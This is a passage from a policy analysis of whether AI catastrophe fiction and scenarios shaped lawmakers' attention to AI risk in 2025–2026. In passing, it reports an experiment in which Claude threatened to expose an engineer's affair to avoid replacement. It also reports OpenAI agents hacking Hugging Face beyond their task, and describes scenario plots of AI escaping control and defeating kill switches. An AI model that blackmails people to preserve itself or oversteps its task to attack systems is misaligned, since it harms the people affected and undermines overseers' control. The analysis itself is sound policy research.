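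Campaigners showed the film in Geneva that same week to diplomats meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. No other film in this section had such a well-chosen audience. But the film did not prompt the talks, because those governments had discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and had agreed in 2016 to set up the expert group that was meeting. Within weeks, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, published a critique arguing that armies would develop defences against such drones and that the film was a poor basis for policy.

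The expert group adopted eleven non-binding principles in 2019. It works by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty, and several military powers, including Russia and the United States, have opposed a new binding treaty. Large majorities in the UN General Assembly have voted for resolutions on the subject since 2023, and the secretary-general called for a binding agreement by 2026. The group's mandate runs up to a review conference in November 2026, and there is still no treaty. *Slaughterbots* gave campaigners a name for the danger and something to show people, but it could not give Russia a reason to sign a treaty.

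### Powerful readers and forgotten stories

| Work | Who mattered | Decision credited to it | What was already under way | Causal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Battle of Dorking" | Gladstone, a hostile reader | Army reform | Cardwell's bill, after Prussia's victories | Very weak |
| Le Queux's stories | Members of the public who reported spies | Secret Service Bureau | Lobbying by officers and strategists | Fair for the general scare, weak for one book |
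| *The Day After* | Reagan, and about 100 million viewers | A softer line towards Moscow | War-plan briefing, Soviet fears | Weak |
| *WarGames* | Reagan | NSDD-145 | An old directive, the NSA's ambitions, real hackers | Good for timing, weaker for content |
| *The Cobra Event* | Clinton | Meeting of April 1998, larger budget request | Law and directive of 1996 | Good for the meeting, weak for the policy |
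| *The Collapse of Western Civilization* | Academics and reviewers | None | Climate negotiations | None to assess |
| Citrini memo | Investors | Share sales | A nervous market | Fair, size unknown |
| *Slaughterbots* | Diplomats | None so far | Talks since 2014 | Very weak |

The two strongest claims both involve a single president, who asked experts whether the danger was real after encountering the fiction. Mass audiences had less influence. The largest, for *The Day After*, shifted its opinion slightly towards the policy that the film's supporters opposed. Le Queux is a partial exception because his readers sent in reports that an official could use.

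Reaching one powerful viewer is not enough, as Reagan's responses to the two 1983 films show. *WarGames* raised a factual question that he could not answer but a general could answer in a week, and it did not challenge anything he believed. *The Day After* challenged the centre of his defence policy, and he said publicly that it "didn't say anything we didn't already know". A president who finishes a story about AI by asking whether a model could really copy itself out of a laboratory is in the same position as Reagan after *WarGames*. A president who has already decided that safety rules would hand victory to China may do with the story what Reagan's staff did with *The Day After*.

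In both of the better cases, officials already had something to propose. The NSA had a directive to revise, and Clinton's staff had programmes to enlarge. Specialists had also helped with the fiction. Ware advised the writers of *WarGames*, and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, reportedly advised Preston and was later among the scientists who briefed Clinton. Some of the influence credited to the stories may therefore have come from experts who were advising both the writers and the government. New America's account of Reagan's missile-defence plan describes science fiction writers influencing him through proposals rather than stories. Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle led a council that sent him reports, and he used language from them in his speech of March 1983.

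All these works are on the list because somebody thought they had succeeded, or because they resemble works that had. *Survivorship bias* is the mistake of judging a method only by the cases that came through some process of selection. British publishers put out at least 300 spy novels between 1901 and 1914, and hardly anyone credits more than a handful of them with changing the government's mind. Suppose that none had any influence at all, but that each had a 1 per cent chance of appearing shortly before an official decision that it seemed to foretell. If those chances were independent, the probability of at least one such coincidence would be

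1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Even if no novel had influenced anyone, a historian who searched through many of them could be nearly certain of finding one that looked influential by chance. In reality, the chances are not independent, because a war scare produces both spy stories and spy agencies. This makes false successes even easier to find.

Two other dramas about nuclear war from the early 1980s do not appear in the usual stories about fiction influencing Reagan. NBC broadcast a miniseries about a Third World War in 1982, and *Testament*, in which people in a small Californian town die of radiation, reached cinemas within weeks of *The Day After*. Kaplan begins by saying that movies rarely influence public policy, though he makes the best case that any film has done so.

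The bias distorts estimates of how often fiction changes decisions, which an advocate with a limited budget needs to know. It can also hide successes, because an official who got an idea from a novel may prefer not to mention it. It does not undermine individual cases that have their own documents, such as Reagan's question to Vessey. A fairer sample would start with officials and what they read or watched, instead of with famous works. Reagan, for example, watched several hundred films as president, and the Camp David screenings are on record. A researcher could identify every film on that record that touched on policy, then search the diaries and minutes from the month after each screening for any sign that he had raised the issue.

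## AI scenarios and attention in Washington, 2025 to 2026

A bipartisan House task force spent most of 2024 studying AI. Its final report, published that December, ran to about 250 pages and made 89 recommendations. It had chapters on privacy, energy, farming, health care and small business, but none on catastrophic risk or loss of control. The Center for AI Policy, a group that wanted binding safety rules, complained in *The Cost of Congressional Inaction on AI Legislation* that the outgoing Congress had produced reports that "essentially kick the can down the road".

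Two Californians, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, led the task force. On 23 July 2026 each introduced a bill about dangerous AI with a colleague from the other party. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) summarises both bills. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, written with Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, written with Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would require companies to keep a way to shut down their most advanced systems.

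*AI 2027* appeared between the report and the bills, but so did several generations of AI models and a series of alarming incidents, so the timing is weak evidence that the scenario influenced the bills. Lieu was also already concerned about AI. In a January 2023 *New York Times* article, he asked readers to imagine autonomous weapons roaming the streets, then revealed that ChatGPT had written the opening.

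### Vance and *AI 2027*

In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". *AI 2027* came out in April. In May the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who had just interviewed Kokotajlo about the scenario, interviewed Vance. Vance said that he was worried about AI and had read *AI 2027*.

Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he did not know. If America paused and China did not, he said, Americans might end up enslaved to AI under Chinese control.

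People who followed the exchange disagreed about whether it was a success for the scenario. Pessimists pointed out that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had shown a senior official how a race with China could end in extinction, and he still saw a pause mainly as a way to lose the race. Optimists replied that Washington had viewed every new technology as a contest with China for a decade. The vice president had treated a pause as conceivable and asked only whether China would join in, which they thought was more than anyone could expect from one piece of writing.

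Both readings depend on what Vance would have said if he had never read *AI 2027*, which nobody knows. His Paris speech is a rough comparison and slightly supports the optimists. However, politicians speak differently in a prepared speech to foreign governments than in a long conversation with a columnist, so the setting may explain some of the change.

The pessimists have a good point about the content of Vance's answer. He doubted a pause for nearly the same reason that the committee in the race ending keeps using Agent-4, though he had read what that led to. He may have remembered the rivalry better than the outcome, or found it more believable than the scenario's AI. He had no feasible way to act on his worry, because there was no pause that both countries could verify. In July the White House published an AI action plan titled *Winning the Race*.

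The scenario had one easily traced effect. It interested a columnist, who publicly asked the vice president about a pause. That is a small amount of policy attention, but few works of fiction about AI have drawn as much.

### *The Matrix* at a House hearing

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing, transcribed in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, illustrated his opening statement with posters and video. He showed a woman whom AI had helped to speak again after a stroke, a therapy chatbot that approved of a teenager's wish to get rid of his parents, and a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. Then he played a clip from *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which machines have enslaved humanity.

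Krishnamoorthi told the committee that it had just seen the last humans fighting "a rogue AI army". He said that China was making an all-out push to dominate artificial general intelligence, which would try to surveil and suppress Americans, and that "the nightmare scenario should be a wake-up call for Congress". He added that nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, until they knew it was safe. The film fits his point about safety better than the one about China, since no government controls its machines.

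He then announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require such systems to share human values and obey the laws that apply to people. He was already drafting the bill, so the clip did not prompt it, and it has not become law. That day he and the Republican chairman introduced a different bill, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models. It followed the committee's own investigation of DeepSeek.

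Four of the fourteen members who spoke at the hearing asked about or described AI systems acting against people's wishes. Besides Krishnamoorthi, they were Neal Dunn of Florida, Jill Tokuda of Hawaii and Moran, none of whom mentioned *The Matrix*. Dunn asked about an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model Claude threatened to reveal an engineer's affair when it appeared that the engineer was about to replace it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told him not to worry because companies carry out and publish such research. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

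Tokuda drew on the testimony of Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, who had told the committee that America was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems and create a threat to everyone, but she ran out of time and requested written answers. Moran asked about AI that does its own research and development. Beall answered that the danger would begin once a system could build its successors. Moran agreed, calling this a critical red line, then said that America had to win the race.

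Dusty Johnson of South Dakota said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. He then asked whether it mattered if data centres were outside the United States, and later whether too much attention to safety would slow America down. His fear was apparently real, but it was about losing to China. An advocate who measured only how frightened the members were would have missed this and counted the testimony as a great success.

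Even so, specialists were pleased. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a level of awareness that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". *Congress Asks Better Questions* quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford calling it the most serious discussion of AGI Congress had ever held. The piece welcomed the progress but still saw too much obsession with beating China.

Six days after the hearing, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws that members had argued about there. The hearing was in the House and about China, so it is unlikely to have persuaded nearly every senator. According to Transformer, several Republican senators and the governor of Arkansas had already come out against the moratorium.

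*AI 2027* had been public for about twelve weeks by the time of the hearing, and Moran's question concerned the mechanism that drives its plot, but nobody there mentioned the scenario. Yudkowsky and Soares's book did not come out until September. One transcript can't show how often members cite these works elsewhere. A search of every hearing transcript and the *Congressional Record* for the two titles and "Why Congress Slept" could show this, but no such count has turned up.

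### Meeting lawmakers in person

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, approaches lawmakers more directly. In December 2024 it began cold-calling British parliamentarians and offering them briefings on the risk of extinction. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, the group ends each briefing by asking the lawmaker to publicly support binding regulation. By 5 May 2026 it reported 125 signatories from several parties. ControlAI says that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign, and that their support has led to two parliamentary debates. It says it did this with fewer than fifteen staff.

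If every signatory had a briefing first, and half of those briefed sign, 125 signatures imply about 250 briefings. The two Houses of Parliament have roughly 1,400 members, so most have not had one. Members who accept a meeting about extinction from a group they have never heard of are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, so the success rate would fall if ControlAI briefed the rest. A backbencher also risks little by signing.

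Even so, a signature publicly identifies the signer, which makes it stronger evidence than the clicks in the AI email experiment. The request also gives lawmakers something they can do before the meeting ends, an option Vance did not have after reading *AI 2027*.

ControlAI's American figures are harder to interpret because they measure the campaign's effort, not what lawmakers did in response. The group counts more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, and more than 195,000 messages that citizens have sent to elected officials with its help. If all the messages had gone to Congress in a single year, they would have made up about 0.25 per cent of its correspondence.

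Nobody has compared plain briefings with future histories, so ControlAI's success in Britain doesn't prove that briefings work better. Krishnamoorthi's hearing is only weak evidence that they do, since members took up what the witnesses told them but not the film.

### Attention before the summer of 2026

Concern in Congress was growing well before the incidents that made headlines. In March 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said in Big Technology's *Senator Mark Warner on AI's Risks* that he wanted to be more optimistic, "but I am terrified". He was talking about jobs. Employers had told him they were using AI to cut staff, and one law firm had stopped taking first-year associates. He expected unemployment among recent graduates to rise from about 9 per cent to 30 per cent.

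Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a round table on AI and American power that a House subcommittee held in April. Members worried about fake pornography, energy use and AI that might refuse a military order. Many were also anxious about Mythos, an Anthropic model so skilled at hacking that the company was offering it only to selected customers. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked the panel whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction".

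Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, came close to the accusation in "Why Congress Slept". He said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible safeguards in place, "and then we fast forward ten years, and the house is on fire". Frost was using a fictional future to blame his own institution, but nothing suggests that he got the idea from a scenario, and people were warning about the future in this way long before AI. The chairman, Eric Burlison of Missouri, mentioned only one work of fiction, *Star Trek*, to compliment a company that had automated its factories.

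Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel of American and Chinese scientists at the Capitol. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that he cited the 2023 statement on extinction and complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the danger. The physicist Max Tegmark came closest to offering a story when he told people to visit the Washington zoo and ask whether the smartest species there was the one in the cages.

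On 4 June Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft AI bill, with provisions ranging from research funding to teacher training. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that they divided it up because a single bill of that size would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees. The science committee approved eleven bills in July. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which went to another committee. The most serious incident of the summer came to light about six weeks after the draft's release.

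On 9 July, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published their essay calling for a slowdown. Axios noted that they knew Congress was gridlocked. Two days later, OpenAI's agents began the attack on Hugging Face described earlier. Congress's interest in AI was far higher after the essay than before it, but nearly all of the increase had other causes.

### September and after

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded a few days later that its own agents were probably responsible. When members of Congress returned from their usual August recess after Labor Day, they had a real case of AI systems doing serious harm that their makers had not intended. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade".

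His message spread widely, and Congress was very busy with AI on Wednesday 9 September. Hindustan Times reported that Ro Khanna of California called for a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida proposed a special session of Congress on AI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted urgent talks with China. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told OpenAI that a subcommittee he leads was investigating the hack, and Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut sent the company his own letter. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Mike Lawler of New York also announced a Stop Rogue AI Act that day, which would have a federal standards agency work out how to find, identify and monitor AI agents.

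The following Saturday, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging companies to build AI more slowly, and the heads of several rivals agreed. House Speaker Mike Johnson said legislation could not be rushed, and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". The House went home to campaign on 16 September. In Summers and McDaniel's *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, a radio interview, the congressional reporter Eric McDaniel says only three or four working days remained when the alarm began. Republicans feared losing their majority and wanted to avoid some awkward votes, including one on impeaching the defence secretary. McDaniel adds that Congress is slow about most things and had not passed its regular spending bills in the normal way since the 2019 budget year.

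Sanders and Greg Casar of Texas published their own bill later in the month. The Associated Press's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* says the bill would ban superintelligence permanently, halt work on other advanced systems until a new Department of AI had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to twenty years in prison. The bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a Google DeepMind engineer who thought an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the present course.

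On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about her electricity bill gave the same answer as one who feared extinction, and voters did not have to rank either concern against the cost of living. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the polls that placed AI well below other issues. Data centres, unlike extinction, are also a local issue. Voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them, and on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill dealing partly with their energy costs.

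Concern about catastrophe did produce some institutions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen House members from both parties. Moran is one of its three chairs. The caucus plans to respond quickly to AI incidents and explain their causes to Congress. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

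By early December, a scandal involving the chief executive of chip maker Nvidia and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset had drawn much of the attention back to exports. On 2 December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and said he would reintroduce his bill in January. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), several bills and drafts were circulating in Congress, but members disagreed on which ideas should become law and whether federal rules should override state ones. A new group named Irreplaceable, which took the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s as its model, had started a seven-figure campaign for a halt to all frontier AI development.

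### What lawmakers gave as their reasons

Statements by members of Congress are the most direct evidence available of what influenced them, and can support some explanations. But members don't always know what influenced them, or admit it when they do.

| When | Who | What they did | What they cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Krishnamoorthi | Announced work on an AGI Safety Act | *The Matrix*, and news of a scientist who wanted a bunker before releasing AGI |
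| June 2025 | Dunn | Asked Anthropic whether to worry | The blackmail experiment |
| March 2026 | Warner | Said that he was terrified | Employers' accounts of job cuts |
| April 2026 | Members at the House round table | Asked about destruction and security | Anthropic's disclosures about Mythos |
| April 2026 | Sanders | Held a panel of scientists | The 2023 statement and forecasts by AI executives |
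| September 2026 | Hawley and Blumenthal | Wrote to OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack |
| September 2026 | Gottheimer and Lawler | Announced a bill on AI agents | The Hugging Face attack |
| December 2026 | Sanders | Called AI a national emergency | Researchers' warnings, cyberattacks, disrupted services, polls |

Only one of these eight entries involves fiction, a Hollywood film that was 26 years old. Vance's remark about *AI 2027* is a second case, but he proposed nothing. The list comes from press reports and one transcript, so it is not a fair sample of Congress. It may also understate the influence of stories, because senators, like Clinton, have good reason to cite real attacks instead of a novel.

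The incidents are the most likely explanation for the September proposals. Hawley, Blumenthal, Gottheimer and Lawler all named the attack, and three of the four asked for information about it or for ways to control the kind of system that had carried it out. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, also links lawmakers' proposals to fear, after the cyber incidents, that developers were losing control of their models. But the incidents can't explain the June 2025 hearing, the April round table or Obernolte and Trahan's draft, which all came earlier. It is unclear whether the incidents prompted the Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Moran introduced a week after Hugging Face's disclosure but may have started drafting much earlier.

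Coxon's warning fits the timing of that week better than the attack does, because the attack had been public for nearly two months. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times, said most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time and this had woken them up. That overstates the novelty, because researchers had been speaking at the Capitol for years. Coxon stood out because he had just left a leading company and seemed to have little to gain from frightening people. His warning also coincided with the return of members of Congress from their summer break, when they would have announced plans about Hugging Face anyway. Sanders and Casar had announced theirs on 3 September, before Coxon resigned. The only lawmaker the article connects with Coxon by name is Ted Cruz of Texas, who shared posts asking whether Coxon was working with advocacy groups. Coxon said the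 decision to leave was his own.

His warning may have caused part of the surge, although he named only a danger and a rough date and did not describe how the danger would unfold. The busiest day of the year followed a real hack and a resignation, which counts against the view that Congress can act only on a vivid account of the future.

The election explains several things that the other causes do not. It sent the House home in the middle of the alarm, and it gave possible presidential candidates, such as the governors of Maryland and California, a reason to publish AI plans that autumn. It also put data centres at the top of the agenda, and candidates McDaniel interviewed raised them unprompted. The election may matter more for 2027 than anything else that happened in the year, because it changes who will run the committees. It does less to explain why members worried about loss of control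 in 2025, when no congressional election was near.

Lobbyists were active on both sides. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reported in February that investors and a co-founder of OpenAI had put $50 million into Leading the Future, a political fund for candidates who favour light regulation. This money helps explain why Congress passed nothing, though partisan deadlock alone might have been enough. It does not explain a surge of proposals for stricter rules. Groups that warn about superintelligence had lobbied for months before the summer. Their meetings would more likely have led to a gradual rise in proposals than a sudden one, but they may have ensured that some offices had a proposal ready.

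Nearly all of this fits Kingdon's account of how subjects reach the agenda. Specialists had drafted bills by June, the attack and Coxon made a problem visible to everyone, and the approaching election made politicians want to be seen responding. Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, wrote that the "AI policy window is open, for now". Stories about AI could have contributed to members' sense that there was a problem, but the attack, the resignation and the election would have happened without them.

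### Whether stories taught lawmakers how to read the incidents

Fiction may also affect how lawmakers interpret later events. A lawmaker who had never considered that AI might act against its makers could have seen the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary hack or as one company's carelessness, while one who had read *AI 2027* might have recognised it as an early step in a longer sequence. A story published in 2025 could therefore have had an effect in 2026.

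Trahan's new draft contains the most suggestive evidence. Its audits would cover AI systems that help build other AI systems, which is how OpenBrain loses control of its agents in *AI 2027*. Moran has the clearest public record of any member of moving from an idea to action. He asked about the same danger in June 2025, later co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, and now leads the caucus that will respond to incidents.

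But Moran had evidently thought about AI systems designing their successors before the hearing, where he heard both Beall and Clark explain the idea. Clark told him that nobody would want a system that occasionally blackmails people to design its own successor. The idea is also much older than *AI 2027*. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, and AI companies now openly discuss this as a goal. Lawmakers can learn about it from many sources, so a clause in a bill is not enough to identify which one a lawmaker used.

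The popularity of kill switches is slight evidence against the influence of stories. Switching the system off fails in the Israel Democracy Institute's story, and it would be useless against Growiec's OnionAI once it had copied itself around the world. A member who had learned from these plots would probably ask how a switch could work against a system that anticipates being switched off. Lieu and Moran may have asked this in private. But the general proposal, which President Trump has also supported, is closer to common sense about machinery than to anything in the stories.

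ControlAI's staff say they often meet lawmakers who had never heard of the risks of superintelligence. They have an interest in saying so, because it makes their briefings look more effective. But if they are right, neither decades of films nor the recent scenarios had done much to make those lawmakers aware of the risks.

Better evidence would have to connect what particular members of Congress read with what they said later. A researcher could collect every member's first public statement about the Hugging Face attack, made before party leaders had circulated talking points, and sort the statements by whether they described a crime, a company's mistake or a system pursuing its own aims. She could then compare members who had read a scenario before July 2026 with similar members who had not. Distinctive phrases would also help. If a senator warned of another "Agent-4", there would be little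 doubt about where she got the idea, but "rogue AI" is too common a phrase to identify a source.

It is hard to find out who had read what. If a researcher asked members now, those who took the attack most seriously might be the most likely to remember having read something that predicted it. Records from before the attack, such as office calendars, reading lists and emails between staff, would avoid this problem, but few offices would hand them over.

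The same test would be easier with briefings, because ControlAI knows the date of each one. A researcher could compare offices briefed before the attack with offices that had accepted an invitation by then but met ControlAI's staff afterwards. Both groups were willing to listen, so a difference between their first statements would be hard to explain by curiosity alone. No comparable list exists for *AI 2027*. Vance is the only senior official in this account whose reading of it can be dated, and he had finished it by May 2025. It would be useful to know whether he thought of it when he heard about Hugging Face.

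## Dismissal, false alarms and other ways the framing can backfire

To show that a message caused a backlash, a researcher has to compare its audience's views with what they thought beforehand, or with the views of similar people who never received it. Two experiments described earlier made such comparisons. In one, a gloomy message lowered support for climate policy among people who doubted climate change. In the other, a story about childcare left state legislators less inclined to work on the issue. No comparable result has been found for a story about an AI catastrophe.

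Complaints from politicians about "doomers" are much easier to find, but they are weaker evidence, because the politician may have held the same opinion for years. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects remarks by David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI until March 2026. He said in May 2025 that Anthropic sensationalised legitimate concerns, accused it of "fear-mongering" in October, and was still attacking its proposals in August 2026. The alarm of September 2026 can't have created an opinion he had expressed sixteen months earlier. His hostility counts as harm from the framing only if a warning made it stronger, or if it spread to people who had been undecided.

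### Dismissal as science fiction

In December 2023 the Senate held a closed forum on AI with "Doomsday Scenarios" in its title. Omaar (2023), in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, gave the senators a careful version of the argument that such scenarios belong to fiction. Hodan Omaar is an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. Her target was the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had made popular, and her argument runs roughly as follows:

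1. Talk of scientists "playing God" conveys a narrative more than it conveys facts.
2. New technologies often attract the claim that humanity has acquired a power it can't control.
3. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, attracted the claim that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Some physicists encouraged the idea. A paper of 2001 said that if space has extra dimensions, future colliders would be "black hole factories".
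4. The collider created no dangerous black hole, and halting the research would have been a mistake.
5. Policymakers should therefore stay clear-eyed when they hear grandiose and uncertain claims about AI.

The comparison shows that respectable papers can support a frightening idea that turns out to be wrong. But nobody can check the danger from superintelligence the way physicists could check the danger from the collider. Cosmic rays, many of them with more energy than the collider produces, have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. The record of past alarms about extinction is also bound to look reassuring, since nobody would be alive to list one that had come true. Warnings of smaller disasters have a more mixed record.

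Omaar said that senators cannot know which experts are right and will have to contend with the risk. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, that would develop tests for artificial general intelligence and plan a response in case anyone built it. Robert Atkinson, who founded her think tank, took a similar position at the House round table of April 2026. "I don't think it's going to kill us", he told members, according to the Associated Press, before urging the government to "seriously fund AI safety research". An advocate who treated Atkinson as an opponent because he rejects the story's ending would lose an ally on research funding.

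Sacks went further in August 2025, declaring that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His post, as summarised in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025), said those narratives had assumed that one leading model would rapidly improve itself and leave every competitor behind. Sacks answered that the best models performed similarly, with companies overtaking each other at every release. He added that models still needed people to prompt them and check their work, and were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives.

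The post replies to the plot of *AI 2027*, in which one company's lead matters a great deal, but in Clymer's story close competition pushes a company into trusting a system it can't check. The post also came more than a year before self-improvement was due to begin in *AI 2027*. The Hugging Face attack has since weakened the claim that people are firmly in charge, though less than it might seem, because people had still set the objective. In OpenAI's account, which the conservative site Townhall quotes, the models broke out "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

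Some members of Congress have taken the warnings seriously rather than ridiculing them. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency" within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In a sympathetic newsletter, *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi says that Greg Casar, who later wrote a bill with Bernie Sanders, was convinced of the danger directly by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He also relays Soares's account of arranging a meeting in Washington with one representative and having about six come through the room, asking how much time was left and what they should do. The Casar case is the best evidence so far that a work containing a fictional AI catastrophe changed a member of Congress's mind. But most of the book is argument, so its story about Sable may have contributed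 little.

### The charge that doom is marketing

A listener can find a warning coherent and still distrust the person giving it. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) express this distrust from the left in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in *The American Prospect*. They write that Coxon's statement set off a "mass panic", the worst setting for making policy, and suggest that executives may really want a slowdown because of their companies' finances. Anthropic and OpenAI spend investors' money very quickly, and a company that struggles to fund its work gains if its competitors agree to slow down too. Amodei had proposed that the largest firms be allowed to coordinate, which Wimbish and Dayen call "cartelization". They interpret his remark that the public needs "a stake" in AI as a request for taxpayers' money, and ask why Congress doesn't use the laws it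 already has.

Republicans make a different version of the charge. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it': Republicans scoff at apocalyptic AI warnings* (2026) quotes Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who saw "rent-seeking", an attempt to obtain rules that protect a company's profits. Rick Scott of Florida said businesses that asked him for regulation when he was governor really wanted less competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own security products. Sacks calls one proposal for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicts it would keep new companies out.

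The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, calls works like *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for companies that want investors to believe artificial general intelligence is close. On this view, *AI 2027* can help these companies even if Kokotajlo and his colleagues didn't intend it to, because a story in which OpenBrain's product can conquer the world makes real AI products seem powerful, even if the story ends badly.

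The charge that these warnings are marketing depends on which customers they are meant for. Investors may like hearing that a product is powerful enough to be dangerous, but officials evidently don't. In October 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio wrote to Amodei to complain of his "panic-inducing commentary". Stan (2026), in *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, notes that the letter arrived before Anthropic's planned public share sale. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that lawmakers and White House advisers had come to see AI leaders as a political liability, partly because they alternated between promising prosperity and predicting doom. Curi also reports that officials were angry that Amodei had attended a meeting with President Trump without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Officials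 would distrust the company even without any talk of extinction, so it is hard to say how much that talk added.

Zvi disputes the charge that warnings about extinction are marketing. He says that AI companies discourage their current employees from discussing extinction, and that worried employees keep resigning so they can speak. Companies that wanted the publicity would presumably let them talk. This argument applies better to Coxon, who resigned, than to Amodei, who talks freely. It didn't satisfy Sacks, who suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

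Most writers of these stories do not sell AI. Growiec is an academic economist, and the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares demand would ruin the companies they are accused of promoting. They have books to sell, donors to satisfy and reputations that depend on the danger being real, but those interests are much smaller than a stake in Anthropic.

A bad motive makes a warning weaker evidence, but it does not make the warning false. Suppose an executive with shares to sell would warn of catastrophe 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent if it were not. A listener who thought the danger 50 per cent likely should raise that estimate only to 57 per cent (0.8 ÷ 1.4). Now suppose an employee would give up a job to issue the same warning 20 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 5 per cent if it were not. That warning should raise the listener's estimate from 50 to 80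 per cent (0.20 ÷ 0.25). The figures are invented, but they show why a future history that rests on quotations from chief executives is open to attack over their motives. Such quotations did not move conservatives in the dial tests of July 2026.

### What false alarms do to later warnings

Weather forecasters worry about the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people stop responding to warnings after earlier ones proved false. Tornadoes are a good test because about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people than would otherwise be expected. Deaths are a better measure than opinions, but Simmons and Sutter could not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning.

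Survey results are less consistent. In 2015, Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found that people who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would respond. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of south-eastern states. Most had little idea how often warnings in their county were wrong, and the actual rate did not predict whether they said they took shelter. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they did.

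A laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) bears most directly on how to write a warning. Participants repeatedly decided whether to treat a town's roads against ice, with advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly affect whether they followed the advice, but telling them the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions.

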